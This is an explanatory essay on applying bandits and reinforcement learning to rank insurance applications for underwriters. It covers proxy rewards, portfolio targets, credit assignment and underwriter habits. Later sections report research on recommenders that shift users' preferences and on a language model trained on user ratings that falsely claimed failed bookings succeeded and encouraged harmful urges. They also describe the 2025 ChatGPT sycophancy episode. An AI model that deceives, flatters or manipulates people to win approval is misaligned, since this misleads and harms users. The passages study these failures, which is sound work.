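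The benefit was smaller in a test on real viewing records from Kuaishou. The system chose one of five videos and saw whether the user watched for more than seven seconds, which served as the proxy. It could then request the outcome, which was how much of the video the user had watched, for a limited share of decisions. The full method had its clearest advantage over a version that ignored the proxy when choosing which outcomes to request when both could request 4–8% of them. At 2%, the full method used most of its requests getting started, and near the 24% maximum, both versions had plenty of information. An insurer that can review one policy in twenty would fall within the 4–8% range, though it would have far fewer than the test's 22,417 decisions.

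### Adding up rewards for each stage

An insurer can also reward clicks, wins and later results together. The usual method gives each stage a weight and adds them up:

reward = click weight × clicks + win weight × wins + value weight × later value

The morning list at the start used 1 point for a click and 10 more for a win. The order of the three classes depends heavily on such choices:

| Click weight | Win weight | Value weight | Class A | Class B | Class C | Ranked first |
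|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | A and B |
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 3.65 | 3.68 | 2.12 | B |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 2.75 | 2.40 | 2.60 | A |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 3.50 | 2.80 | 4.20 | C |

With weights of 1 for a click and 10 for a win, class C ranks first only if the value weight is above 5.9. All of these weights might seem reasonable, and the insurer could not determine from the click and win records which to choose.

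Delay also changes the effective weights. If later value takes a year to appear, the system uses the weights in the top row and ranks Class C last for its entire first year, whatever value weight the insurer has chosen.

The shopping platform Taobao faces a similar choice in ranking search results. *DCEO* (Zhang, Dong et al., 2026) describes a system that takes the logarithms of predicted clicks, additions to the cart, purchases and sales value, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. If an insurer did this with its clicks per showing, wins per click and value per win, all with a weight of 1, it would get the logarithm of value per showing and the right ranking. Doubling the weight on clicks would put class A first.

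Taobao's developers traditionally set such weights by hand and adjusted them through repeated live tests. DCEO instead trains a model to choose weights for each search, using an additional score aimed at a customer's spending over several days. Because a score can predict spending without causing it, the developers wanted one that would raise spending when the ranking gave it more weight. In a 41-day live test, the learned score brought in 0.36% more sales value than a conventional score based on predicted sales. The model still has to estimate the score's effect on spending from past behaviour, so its estimates may be wrong despite the positive live result.

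An insurer can avoid arbitrary weights by making each reward equal to the change in a file's expected value. A click on a class C application raises its expected final value to 0.40 × 4 = 1.6, so the click earns 1.6. A win then earns the remaining 2.4, and a loss takes the 1.6 back:

| Class | Click | Win after a click | Loss after a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.3 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| B | +0.2 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
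| C | +1.6 | +2.4 | −1.6 |

Each file ends up with its full value if it wins and 0 if it loses. The average click reward per showing is 0.15 for class A, 0.08 for B and 0.32 for C, so the system ranks the classes correctly before any wins arrive.

This method depends on accurate estimates. If class C's true chance of a win after a click were 0.05, the system would eventually withdraw most of the click rewards as quotes were recorded as lost, but this would take months, and the system would favour class C in the meantime. If an insurer never recorded its expired quotes as lost, the system would never withdraw those rewards. The insurer also has to revise the value of each win as claims come in and its portfolio changes.

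## Rewarding the effect on a whole portfolio

The effect of a win on the portfolio depends on what the insurer already covers. A tenth coastal building may help, because it brings in premium and the insurer could still pay the claims if a hurricane hit all ten. A hundredth may hurt, because one storm could then produce more claims than the insurer can pay. *Insurance portfolio simulation with a quantum circuit* (2026) explains that combining many weakly correlated risks makes total claims steadier, but that home and motor policies that seem only loosely related can produce large claims together in a hurricane, flood or hailstorm.

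Suppose yearly claims on each building have a standard deviation of 1. If the claims are independent, going from 10 buildings to 100 cuts the standard deviation per building from 0.32 to 0.10. If the correlation between any two buildings' claims is 0.3, the same growth cuts it only from 0.61 to 0.55, so adding coastal buildings raises total risk almost as fast as total premium.

The simplest way to handle this is to limit total risk. The underwriting agent in *Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* (2026) accepts the most profitable set of applications whose total risk fits within the insurer's capital. It calculates this total by adding up each application's value at risk, a loss that the application has only a small probability of exceeding. This sum ignores correlation, so a hundred coastal buildings use up the same capital as a hundred scattered ones with the same individual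 risks.

### A target portfolio as part of the reward

Young and colleagues use a target instead of a limit. They call the task portfolio pursuit and set it on a price comparison website, where customers arrive one at a time and several insurers quote for each. An investor can buy the missing shares at once, but an insurer has to wait for the right customer to ask for a quote. Their model has four parts:

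- **State:** the current customer, the portfolio so far and the time left in the period.
- **Action:** the price, which is the customer's expected cost C times a number *a* between 1 and 2.
- **Profit:** C(a − 1) if the customer accepts, and 0 otherwise.
- **Portfolio loss:** a penalty at the end of the period for missing the target.

total reward = sum of profits − λ × loss

loss = average over categories of |f − f\*| / max(f, f\*)

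Here f is the number of customers the insurer has in a category, such as an occupation or age group, and f\* is the target. The loss runs from 0 to 1, so λ is the profit the insurer would give up to move from the worst possible portfolio to the best.

The tests use five categories and a λ of 2,000, so the penalty for each category is at most 400. If a category's target is 10 customers, going from 4 to 5 cuts its penalty by 40, from 240 to 200. Going from 10 to 11 raises the penalty from 0 to about 36.

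The shape of the loss matters as much as the target. The table compares theirs with a squared loss, scaled so that both give 40 for the fifth customer:

| Change in the category (target 10) | Young and colleagues' loss | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | +40 | +40 |
| 9 to 10 | +40 | +4 |
| 10 to 11 | −36 | −4 |
| 19 to 20 | −11 | −69 |
| 99 to 100 | −0.4 | −651 |

Under the loss function that Young and colleagues use, an insurer already far over its target has almost no reason to stop going further over. That may be acceptable when the target is for customer age groups, but it would be dangerous when the target is for coastal buildings. Young and colleagues point out that their method works with any loss function, so an insurer could substitute one that grows with concentration.

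A learner can't represent any of this if the portfolio isn't part of its input. Suppose an insurer with a target of 10 coastal buildings wins 20 in a year. With the first loss, the first ten earn 400 in total and the next ten lose 200, an average of +10 per win. A system whose only input is whether a building is coastal would learn this average and apply it to every coastal building, which is too low for the first and too high for the twenty-first.

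### Working backwards from the end

Young and colleagues write V for the value of having a given portfolio at a given time, counting the profits still to come and the final penalty. A new customer's marginal value is a difference:

marginal value = V(portfolio with the customer) − V(portfolio without the customer)

The best price maximises:

chance of acceptance × (profit + marginal value)

The insurer should therefore subtract the marginal value from the customer's expected cost when setting a price. If the expected cost is £500, it should price as if the cost were £460 when the marginal value is +£40, and £536 when it is −£36. Suppose the chance of acceptance falls steadily from 100% at a price of £500 to 0% at £600. With no portfolio goal, the best price is £550, which has a 50% chance of acceptance. The best price is £530 (70% chance) for the customer with a marginal value of +£40 and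 £568 (32% chance) for the one with −£36.

The insurer can calculate V backward from the end of the period, when a portfolio's value is just its penalty. One step earlier, the value is the average result of making the best offer to the last customer. The insurer repeats this calculation for each earlier customer, back to the first.

For example, suppose an insurer has 9 of the 10 customers it wants in a category. If the current customer is the last to come, winning them is worth 40. If one more will come later, with a 30% chance of accepting, winning the current customer is worth only 28 (0.7 × 40), because the later one might have filled the place anyway. With ten more to come, it is worth about 1. This example ignores profit and assumes that the insurer can turn customers away once it has ten, but it shows why the state should include the time left.

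There are too many possible portfolios to value each one. Instead, at each backward step, the method samples 24 portfolios, estimates their values using 500 past customers, and fits a linear model to the results. After the last step, it trains a neural network on all the estimates. Half of the sampled portfolios are chosen to cover a wide range, so that the network still gives sensible values if the insurer ends up with an unusual portfolio. Young and colleagues also found it essential to subtract the average value at each step, which leaves prices unchanged because they depend only on differences in value between portfolios.

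### What the simulation found

In the simulation, the insurer competed with five others that had no target portfolio. Each of the 24 trials had a new random target and eight test periods of 1,000 customers. The baseline, which imitates current industry practice, adjusted prices in each customer category by up to 2%, depending on whether the insurer usually won too many or too few customers in that category. It didn't take into account the portfolio so far.

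| Average per period | Reinforcement learning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | £6,916 | £6,444 |
| Portfolio loss × 2,000 | 856 | 834 |
| Total reward | 6,060 | 5,610 |

Reinforcement learning earned 7% more profit than the other method, and the difference in portfolio loss was not statistically significant. But neither method came close to its target. The targets were always about twice or half the usual number of customers, so an insurer that ignored them would have a weighted loss of roughly 1,000. Each method removed only about a sixth of that loss. The experiment therefore supports the claim that learning can make portfolio pursuit cheaper more strongly than the claim that it can reshape a portfolio.

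The comparison also depends on a baseline that Young and colleagues built themselves, and they acknowledge that real practice is more complex. Their method assumes that nobody leaves the portfolio during the period. This is reasonable for a website that sees 1,000 customers in a day or less, but an underwriter might take a year to quote that many, and by then some customers will have cancelled or moved to another insurer. The method also relies on a model of how customers respond to prices, so errors in that model lead to bad prices.

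### From prices to a ranked list

Young and colleagues set prices and do not rank options. Their formula suggests a ranking score, although they neither propose nor test one:

score = chance of a win if shown × (profit + marginal value)

Suppose a coastal building and an inland warehouse each have a 15% chance of a win if shown. A win would bring a profit of 100 for the coastal building and 110 for the warehouse, and the warehouse has no effect on the portfolio goal. When the insurer has four coastal buildings and wants ten, the coastal building scores 0.15 × 140 = 21 and the warehouse scores 16.5. When the insurer already has ten, the same coastal building scores 9.5 and drops below the warehouse.

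If the insurer is one coastal building short, every coastal application gets credit for filling the same gap, and coastal applications could take up the whole list of recommendations. The system should choose one application at a time and recalculate the value of the rest after each choice. If the first coastal application has a 15% chance of filling the gap, the marginal value of the second falls from 40 to about 29. Open quotes cause a similar problem. An insurer with eight coastal buildings and ten open coastal quotes, each with a 30% chance of success, can expect to end up with eleven buildings, so it should count the three expected wins as part of its portfolio.

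Do, Dohmatob and colleagues (2022) provide some theory for scoring options this way in *Contextual bandits with concave rewards, and an application to fair ranking*. They study systems whose goal depends on the running averages of several rewards. At each decision, the system scores options by how much they would improve the goal given the current averages, and an ordinary bandit learns from those scores. They prove that the results approach the best possible over time, even though the system does not plan ahead.

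The proof requires that new situations keep coming from the same distribution and that the goal be concave, meaning each additional unit of the same thing adds no more value than the one before. The squared loss satisfies the second condition, but Young and colleagues' loss doesn't, because its penalty for each extra customer shrinks beyond the target. The guarantee also applies to the long run, while an insurer with a yearly target may have only a few chances left in December to meet it.

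Even so, the result strengthens the case for starting with a bandit, as long as the portfolio is part of its input. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that full reinforcement learning adds risk but no return where a rule that considers only immediate reward already captures the available value.

### Evidence from investment

The closest test of a portfolio-aware list comes from retail investment. *One Basket, Many Experts* (Unno, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) starts with the ten shares that a brokerage's most successful customers bought most. These tend to be popular shares whose prices move together. The method keeps the top of the list and replaces the last few shares, one at a time, with the share least correlated with those already chosen. The brokerage decides how many to replace.

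Unno and colleagues tested this on real transaction and price records from 2018 to 2022, limited to 92 stocks. The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to its variability, and the hit rate is the proportion of users who later bought at least one recommended stock.

| Places replaced | Sharpe ratio | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.79 | 73% |
| 2 | 2.06 | 70% |
| 4 | 2.12 | 67% |

The gain came from higher returns, not lower risk. Replacing four shares reduced the average correlation by about 30%, but the new shares were individually more volatile, so the list as a whole varied as much as before. Filling the four places at random gave an average Sharpe ratio of 2.03, so most of the improvement came from dropping the popular shares.

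The test periods in the table overlap heavily. In six half-year periods that do not overlap, the Sharpe ratio rose in four and fell in two, and the average gain was not statistically significant. The hit rate fell in all six, though this drop may be overstated because users chose their purchases without seeing the new list.

Every user also received the same list, whatever they already owned, so the method diversifies the recommendations but not necessarily each user's portfolio. An insurer would have to compare each application with its existing business as well as with the rest of the morning's list.

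Other financial models do include the current position. In *A Hybrid Framework for Reinsurance Optimization* (2025), the model receives the insurer's surplus and claims history before adjusting the insurer's reinsurance, the cover insurers buy for themselves. In lending, *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) uses reinforcement learning because loan decisions change applicants' wealth and later behaviour. Neither model ranks options for a professional to choose from.

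### Dividing a year's result among many wins

An insurer judges its portfolio partly by its loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. If the ratio worsens after a year with 200 wins, the learning system has to work out which wins were responsible, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Blaming all 200 equally would penalise the policy on an inland warehouse for a storm on the coast. The insurer can trace each claim to a policy, but this doesn't show how much of the loss was due to luck or to the combined effect of many policies.

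One large event can hide other changes in a portfolio's results. Travelers (2025) reported that claims and expenses in its personal insurance business rose from 96.9% of premiums in the first quarter of 2024 to 115.2% a year later. Catastrophes, mainly the January wildfires in California, added 40.9 percentage points to the 2025 figure. Without catastrophes and revisions to earlier years' claims, the figure improved from 86.1% to 79.9%. A system rewarded on the headline figure would have learned that its choices had got worse, even though the underlying business had improved.

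Other insurers had the same experience. Hammel and Adeel (2025) reported for S&P Global that the loss ratio for US homeowners insurance rose from 56.4% to 101.2% over the same period, and Chubb's rose from 50.8% to 200.9%.

An insurer can't practically wait for the luck to average out. Suppose a hurricane strikes one year in twenty and adds 200 percentage points to a coastal portfolio's loss ratio, while better selection would lower the ratio by 5 points. The hurricanes alone give the yearly ratio a standard deviation of 44 points. The insurer would need nearly 300 years of results before the margin of error on its average fell to 5 points.

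Actuaries have a better method. Under the Actuarial Standards Board's *Proposed Revision of Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 39* (2026), a draft US standard, actuaries should identify catastrophe losses where practicable, because these can distort historical insurance data. The draft allows them, for example, to cap past losses and use a catastrophe model, such as a simulation of possible storms, to estimate the expected cost above the cap.

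A learning system could do the same with its reward. Suppose a coastal building pays a premium of 10,000 and has expected ordinary claims of 4,000, plus a 5% chance each year of 60,000 in hurricane damage. If the reward used actual hurricane losses, it would average 6,000 in 19 years out of 20 and −54,000 in the other. If it instead subtracted the expected hurricane loss of 3,000 each year, it would average 3,000 every year. The long-run average is the same if the catastrophe model is right.

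Deleting hurricane losses would be a mistake, because the coastal building would then appear to earn 6,000 a year. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents a method that removes the part of a reward that the learner can't influence, so that the learner needs fewer trials. The method assumes that the reward is the sum of this part and a part the learner can influence. Hurricane losses don't fit that assumption, because they depend on both the weather, which the insurer can't influence, and how many buildings the insurer chooses to cover in the storm's path.

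The expected hurricane cost also leaves out concentration, since it is 3,000 whether the building is the first in the portfolio or the hundredth. To account for concentration, the insurer could run the catastrophe model with and without the new building and charge the building for the increase in the portfolio's loss in a very bad year.

The Shapley value, from game theory, is a general way to divide a joint result. It credits each contributor with the average difference it makes across all possible orders of joining. If an insurer with a target of 10 coastal buildings wins 11 identical ones, the total portfolio effect under Young and colleagues' loss is about +364, and each building's share is +33. These shares divide the past result fairly, but the system needs the marginal value to guide its next decision, because a twelfth building would reduce the total by about 30.

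Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, adapt the idea to reinforcement learning by replaying a recorded sequence with some of the actions changed. In one test task, the last action determines the reward on one path, and a coin toss determines it on the other. Their method correctly gives no credit to the last action before a lucky toss. They prove that replacing the original rewards with these shares leaves the best policy unchanged, but they tested the method only in three small, simple environments. An insurer can't replay a year of business with different wins, so it would need a simulation, and the accuracy of the credit would depend on the accuracy of that simulation.

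### Who chooses the target

Young and colleagues take the target portfolio as given and say that managers usually set such goals, as Steenbergen also described at Federato. Reasons for a target can include a company's reputation, its ability to pay claims, and protection against systematic errors in its models.

Managers could also calculate a target mix of insurance business. *Multi periods mean-DCVaR optimization* (2026) optimises this mix over several years using simulated profits from each line. It presents the result as support for underwriting and capital decisions, not as a precise forecast. The optimiser takes the simulated relationships between lines as given, so any error in them carries over into the target.

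A target can also address the wrong risk. *Cloud failure and cyber insurance* (2026) considers insurers whose clients depend on a few cloud providers. A portfolio that balances profit against the ordinary variation in separate claims can still have too many clients that depend on one provider, and it isn't designed to withstand that provider's failure. A target that specifies only the number of clients by industry or size would not account for this risk.

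If managers set the wrong target, a system that pursues it more effectively does more harm. Suppose the right number of coastal buildings is 10 but managers set the target at 20. Under Young and colleagues' loss, going from 10 buildings to 20 earns 200 in portfolio reward, but it would lose 200 if the target were 10. The system will offer better prices to win those extra buildings, or rank them higher in an underwriter's list. More data on clicks and wins won't correct the mistake, because each of those wins brings the portfolio closer to the target managers set. Claims might reveal it eventually, but if the danger is a rare hurricane, the insurer could have many good years first. Managers would do better to test the target before the system uses it, by estimating how much a single large storm or cloud failure would cost the target portfolio.

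## What the system learns about the person who decides

Even with the right target, a system can improve the portfolio only through applications that underwriters open. It can raise its reward by finding better applications or by finding ones that a particular underwriter opens readily, so it learns about the underwriter as well as the applications.

### Habits

In the earlier example, class C, the new line, got 0.20 clicks per showing. Suppose this is the average for a team of five underwriters. One is a specialist who opens 60% of class C files, and the other four each open 10%. All five open half of the class A files, and a file's chance of winning is the same whoever opens it.

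| | Class A | Class C, specialist | Class C, each colleague | Class C, whole team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks per showing | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Value per showing | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

A system trained on the whole team's clicks ranks class C below class A for everyone, including the specialist, who opens class C more often. The colleagues' habits will shape a new recruit's list in the same way. A separate model for each underwriter would solve this, but each model would learn from only about 60 decisions a month instead of the team's 300, and class C would stay hidden from the other four underwriters.

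Rewarding value instead of clicks doesn't fully solve the problem either. An opened class C file is worth 1.6 and an opened class A file only 0.3, but for the four colleagues, class C is worth barely more per showing because they open class C files much less often.

The algorithm Ross described learns from each click to show similar accounts, so how an underwriter treats individual files also affects which kinds of business the system shows. An underwriter who skips a few cyber files from restaurants may see fewer from hotels.

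Many habits are expertise, though, and Ross's case for learning from clicks depends on underwriters having good instincts. An underwriter who always skips nightclubs may have seen what their claims look like. Junior staff could learn from a system trained on those clicks, even after the underwriter retires. But an underwriter who skips nightclubs because the files are thick would produce the same clicks. Results can help distinguish the two. If the specialist's class C files win often and prove profitable, the colleagues are probably avoiding class C out of habit, unless the specialist picks only the best files or is unusually good at quoting them.

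*Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how a habit can also keep itself going. In the paper's model, people learn how much they like an option only by taking it up. In each round the system offers two options and sees which one the person picks. Someone may turn down the best option because of a mistaken impression, never find out what it is worth, and so turn it down again. These mistakes depend on what the person has tried before, so they can accumulate, whereas bandit methods usually treat them as random noise that averages out.

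Yao and colleagues designed an algorithm that allows for this and proved that the total reward it loses over T rounds grows roughly no faster than T^(½ + γ), where γ (gamma) is larger for people who learn more slowly. Quadrupling the number of rounds about doubles the loss when γ is close to 0, multiplies it by 2.8 when γ is ¼, and quadruples it when γ is ½. In that last case, the person's estimates never settle and the loss grows as fast as the number of rounds, so the system is no longer improving. The experiments used synthetic data, but the mechanism seems likely to apply to underwriters. Class C's click rate in its first month is probably a poor guide to its click rate once the team has quoted twenty of those files.

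### Deference

An underwriter may also open a file because the system recommended it. Suppose an underwriter opens 30% of the contractor files in the inbox but 50% of those at the top of the recommended list, and opens 40% of marine files, which the system never lists. The system records 50% for contractors and 40% for marine, so it keeps contractors at the top, although the underwriter would open marine files more often if neither type were recommended. Each time the system recommends another contractor file, it adds to the misleading evidence.

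Some of that 20-point difference is position bias. An insurer could measure the rest by leaving the score and the "recommended" label off a random share of listed files and comparing the clicks at each position. Deferring to the list can be sensible if it is better than the underwriter's own judgment, but it still distorts the click data, because the clicks then partly reflect the system's earlier ranking.

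Wins are a partial check, because the customer doesn't know what the system recommended. But an underwriter who trusts the list may work harder on a recommended file or offer a better price, which would also make a win more likely.

*A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos, 2023) summarises earlier research as finding that people usually follow recommendations that fit their expertise and may ignore ones that contradict their opinions. If underwriters do the same, their deference to recommendations will mostly inflate the clicks on familiar business and do little for class C.

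### Planning for advice that people ignore

A system can take into account how often people follow its advice. In the model that Faros and colleagues use, the person follows each recommendation with probability θ (theta), the adherence level, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The system estimates θ as the share of its recommendations that the person has followed. It then uses θ when it works out the value of a recommendation:

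value = reward now + λ × [θ × future value if the person follows the next advice + (1 − θ) × future value if the person does as usual]

λ (lambda) sets how much the future counts. Ordinary Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, assumes that the best next action will always happen, which amounts to setting θ to 1.

The best recommendation can depend on θ, the share of the system's advice that the underwriter follows. Suppose a broker has a small contractor account that would cost the insurer 1 to take on, but the broker would then send a large account worth 10. The underwriter would quote the large account only if they followed the system's advice. The system could instead recommend a warehouse worth 5 today. Ignoring the delay before the large account arrives, the small account is worth 10θ − 1, which is 9 if the underwriter always follows advice but only 4 if they follow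 half of it. The system should recommend the warehouse if θ is below 0.6.

Faros and colleagues tested the method on simulated versions of two problems, ordering stock for a shop and deciding when to repair a machine. With θ at 0.7, the method earned more than ordinary Q-learning and more than the simulated person's usual behaviour. With θ below 0.5, it did only slightly better than the usual behaviour, which is unsurprising when people ignore most of the advice.

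The method makes strong assumptions: it uses a single θ for all advice, and it requires the system to know exactly what the person would do without the advice. Faros and colleagues prove that the method finds the best recommendations if the learning rate shrinks over time, but they kept the rate fixed at 0.9 in their simulations. An insurer would have to exclude files that the underwriter would have opened anyway from its estimate of θ, or the estimate would be too high.

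### When to give no advice

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, let adherence vary with the situation and the advice, and they allow the system to say nothing. If it says nothing, the person acts as usual. If it gives advice and the person rejects it, the person chooses among the other options. For a choice between two files, this means:

gain from advice = (θ − p) × (value of the recommended file − value of the other file)

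Here p is the chance that the person would choose the recommended file without advice. Take an underwriter choosing between a class C file, worth 1.6 once opened, and a class A file, worth 0.3:

| Chance of choosing class C without advice | Chance with advice | Gain from advice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | +0.39 |
| 10% | 15% | +0.07 |
| 90% | 95% | +0.07 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.13 |

Advice interrupts people, so Chen and colleagues subtract a fixed penalty each time the system gives it. With a penalty of 0.1, only the advice in the first row is worth giving. The second underwriter would rarely listen, and the third hardly needs help. In the last row, advice does harm even without a penalty, because in this model someone who rejects the advice also avoids the recommended file. That seems too pessimistic, since a person can ignore the advice and still choose the file for their own reasons.

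An insurer that finds it hard to quantify the cost could instead limit the amount of advice, for example to three suggestions a day. Another reason to limit advice is that people who get too many ads or promotional emails may quickly stop paying attention to them, which Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) call recommendation fatigue in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*.

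Chen and colleagues tested their method on simulated players of a video game, who steer a bird past walls and collect stars. One player always went for the nearest stars and the other concentrated on avoiding walls. Both followed advice to climb steeply 70% of the time and all other advice 90% of the time. The system learned to advise each player mainly where that player was weak, which was in the parts of the game with walls for the star collector and in the parts with stars for the cautious player.

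Chen and colleagues' algorithm starts by assuming that the player will follow all advice, and lowers its estimates when the player doesn't. LinUCB applies the same optimism to options, and here it leads the system to try advice before dropping it. But the method treats people's habits as fixed, and the researchers say they don't aim to change them. If an underwriter rejects class C files only because the line is new, the system may stop recommending them before the underwriter has had a chance to learn the line.

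### Changing what people accept

A system that plans ahead can also respond to a reluctant person by changing what that person will accept later. Theocharous and colleagues give the example of a car maker's website, which could offer each visitor a discount at once or first show a finance offer and a service deal and save the discount for a later visit. Suppose the immediate discount gets 10 clicks from 100 people who visit once each, while the gradual approach gets 24 clicks from 100 people who visit three times each. The gradual approach lowers clicks per visit from 10% to 8% but raises clicks per person from 0.10 to 0.24. A bandit would choose the immediate discount, while a system that plans ahead would choose the gradual approach.

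An insurer might welcome this kind of influence. Suppose that showing the four reluctant colleagues some easy class C files raises their click rate on class C from 0.10 to 0.50. The value per showing would rise from 0.16 to 0.80, so a planning system rewarded for value would get more reward by teaching them the new line. A system rewarded for clicks would gain nothing over showing them class A, which already has a click rate of 0.50. It might get more clicks by getting underwriters used to short, easy files.

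Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) argue in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* that a system has an incentive to change a person's interests if its recommendations can do so and the change raises its expected reward. Changing interests can affect reward because interests influence later clicks. The system doesn't need an explicit record of the person's interests, because clicks reveal enough about them. A system can have this incentive without acting on it. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that it acts on the incentive if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations couldn't change people's interests.

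They tested this in a simulation with 30 recommendations per user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing news source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the other two types. Whenever the system showed users an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

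A Q-learning system found a three-part strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested what the user liked. In the second quarter, it showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more left-wing. In the second half, it showed them mostly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users, but it didn't try to polarise centrists, whom it couldn't influence in this way.

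The manipulative strategy earned about the same reward as a simple alternative, which recommended the first ten articles at random and then kept to the most successful source. Some of the alternative's reward may have come from accidental polarisation, because the random articles included some from the opposing side. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept producing the manipulative strategy when a safer one did about as well.

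In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared systems that look ahead with ones that consider only the next click. They measured how much simulated users valued the items they chose, first by their preferences at the time and then by their initial preferences. They also tested systems penalized for moving users away from their initial preferences, or from the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

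| System | Value by current preferences | Value by original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Next click only | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Next click only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The planning system produced the most engagement, but users got nothing of value as judged by their original preferences. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues deliberately made some preferences easier to serve than others, so that a planning system could increase engagement by shifting them. The experiment therefore can't show how common such shifts are on real platforms.

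The penalty in its present form is also unsuitable for an insurer. Underwriters' preferences should change as they gain experience, and a system that kept those preferences close to their initial state would treat learning about class C as harm.

### Whether looking only one step ahead prevents it

The next-click system in the table also moved users away from their original preferences, though less far. A common reply to these results is that a system that ignores future rewards has no incentive to change people, which is another argument for starting with a bandit. Such a system can still change people as a side effect, just as a system that hides class C keeps underwriters ignorant of it without being built to do so.

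The incentive can also return by accident. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with a simple game in which a learner chooses each round whether to take or invest. Taking always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but investing earns 1 more in the next one. A learner that maximizes only its current-round reward should always take, and ordinary learners did.

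Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. When the groups were large, many learners began to invest. The outer loop compared them after several rounds, by which time those that had been investing were earning more. An insurer would create a similar loop if it tried several versions of its system and each quarter kept the one whose underwriters clicked most.

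Even without an outer loop, a Q-learning system that ignored future rewards kept investing 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. It rarely changed its choice, so when it invested, it had usually invested in the previous round too, and it credited the current choice with the benefit of the earlier one. A bandit could make the same mistake with an underwriter used to easy files, crediting today's list for a willingness to click that earlier lists created.

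In a simulated news recommender, the outer loop made predictions of users' clicks more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that none would stay long enough to benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked well in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

### Language models trained on approval

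A language model has more ways to win approval than a ranking system because it writes the text as well as choosing what to show people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model had to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to react badly to news of an error, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

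In another task, users described harmful urges, such as a wish to take drugs. The model learned to encourage the users who rewarded encouragement and to give the others appropriate advice, even when the first group made up only 2% of users. That group was fairly easy to recognise because their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Each conversation was a single exchange, so the model didn't need to plan ahead to learn this behaviour, and limiting it to immediate rewards would not have stopped it from doing so.

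Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using other language models to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Something similar happened with real users in 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 25 update led ChatGPT to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term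 feedback.

According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought the updated model seemed slightly "off" before the launch, but OpenAI went ahead because users in A/B tests liked it. Testing whether users like a model is unlikely to reveal that it has learned to seek their approval.

Insurers could have the same problem if a language model writes the summaries that underwriters read before deciding whether to open a file. If the model is rewarded when they click to open the file, it can get more reward by leaving out details that might put them off, such as a leaking roof.

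## Why the loop narrows the options shown

What the system learns about applications and underwriters also determines which kinds of business disappear from the list. The insurer wants some narrowing, meaning a fall over time in the range of options shown. Narrowing is justified when the system drops a poor option after a fair trial. Class B, the contractors, is worth 0.08 per showing compared with 0.15 for class A, so an insurer with plenty of class A applications gains by showing fewer contractors. But a fair trial takes more than about 125 showings of each class, because at that point the margin of error on the gap would still be as large as the gap itself. Narrowing is also justified when the portfolio has no room for another option of the same kind, such as a hundredth coastal building.

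Narrowing is unjustified when the system drops a good option because of bad luck or a lack of data. The records often look the same whether the dropped option was good or bad, with a few poor results followed by no more showings.

### A run of bad luck

Suppose a system drops any class that has no win in its first 20 showings. The chance of this is easy to calculate:

chance of no success in n showings = (1 − success rate)ⁿ

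Class C wins 8% of the time, so the chance that it gets no wins in 20 showings and the system drops it is 0.92²⁰, or 19%. If the system instead uses clicks, which Class C gets 20% of the time, and allows only five showings, the chance of being dropped is 0.80⁵, or 33%.

| Class | Value per showing | No win in 20 showings | No click in 5 showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: familiar property | 0.15 | 4% | 3% |
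| B: contractors | 0.08 | 3% | 8% |
| C: new line | 0.32 | 19% | 33% |

Both rules are most likely to drop class C, the most valuable class, because its value comes from a few large wins. If an insurer tried five new lines as good as class C, the 20-showing rule would drop at least one 65% of the time. A trial of 36 showings would cut each line's risk of being dropped to 5%, but bad lines would get the longer trial too.

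If the system repeats the test and drops a class after any 20 showings in a row without a win, it will eventually drop every class. Class C would last 54 showings on average and class A would last 165.

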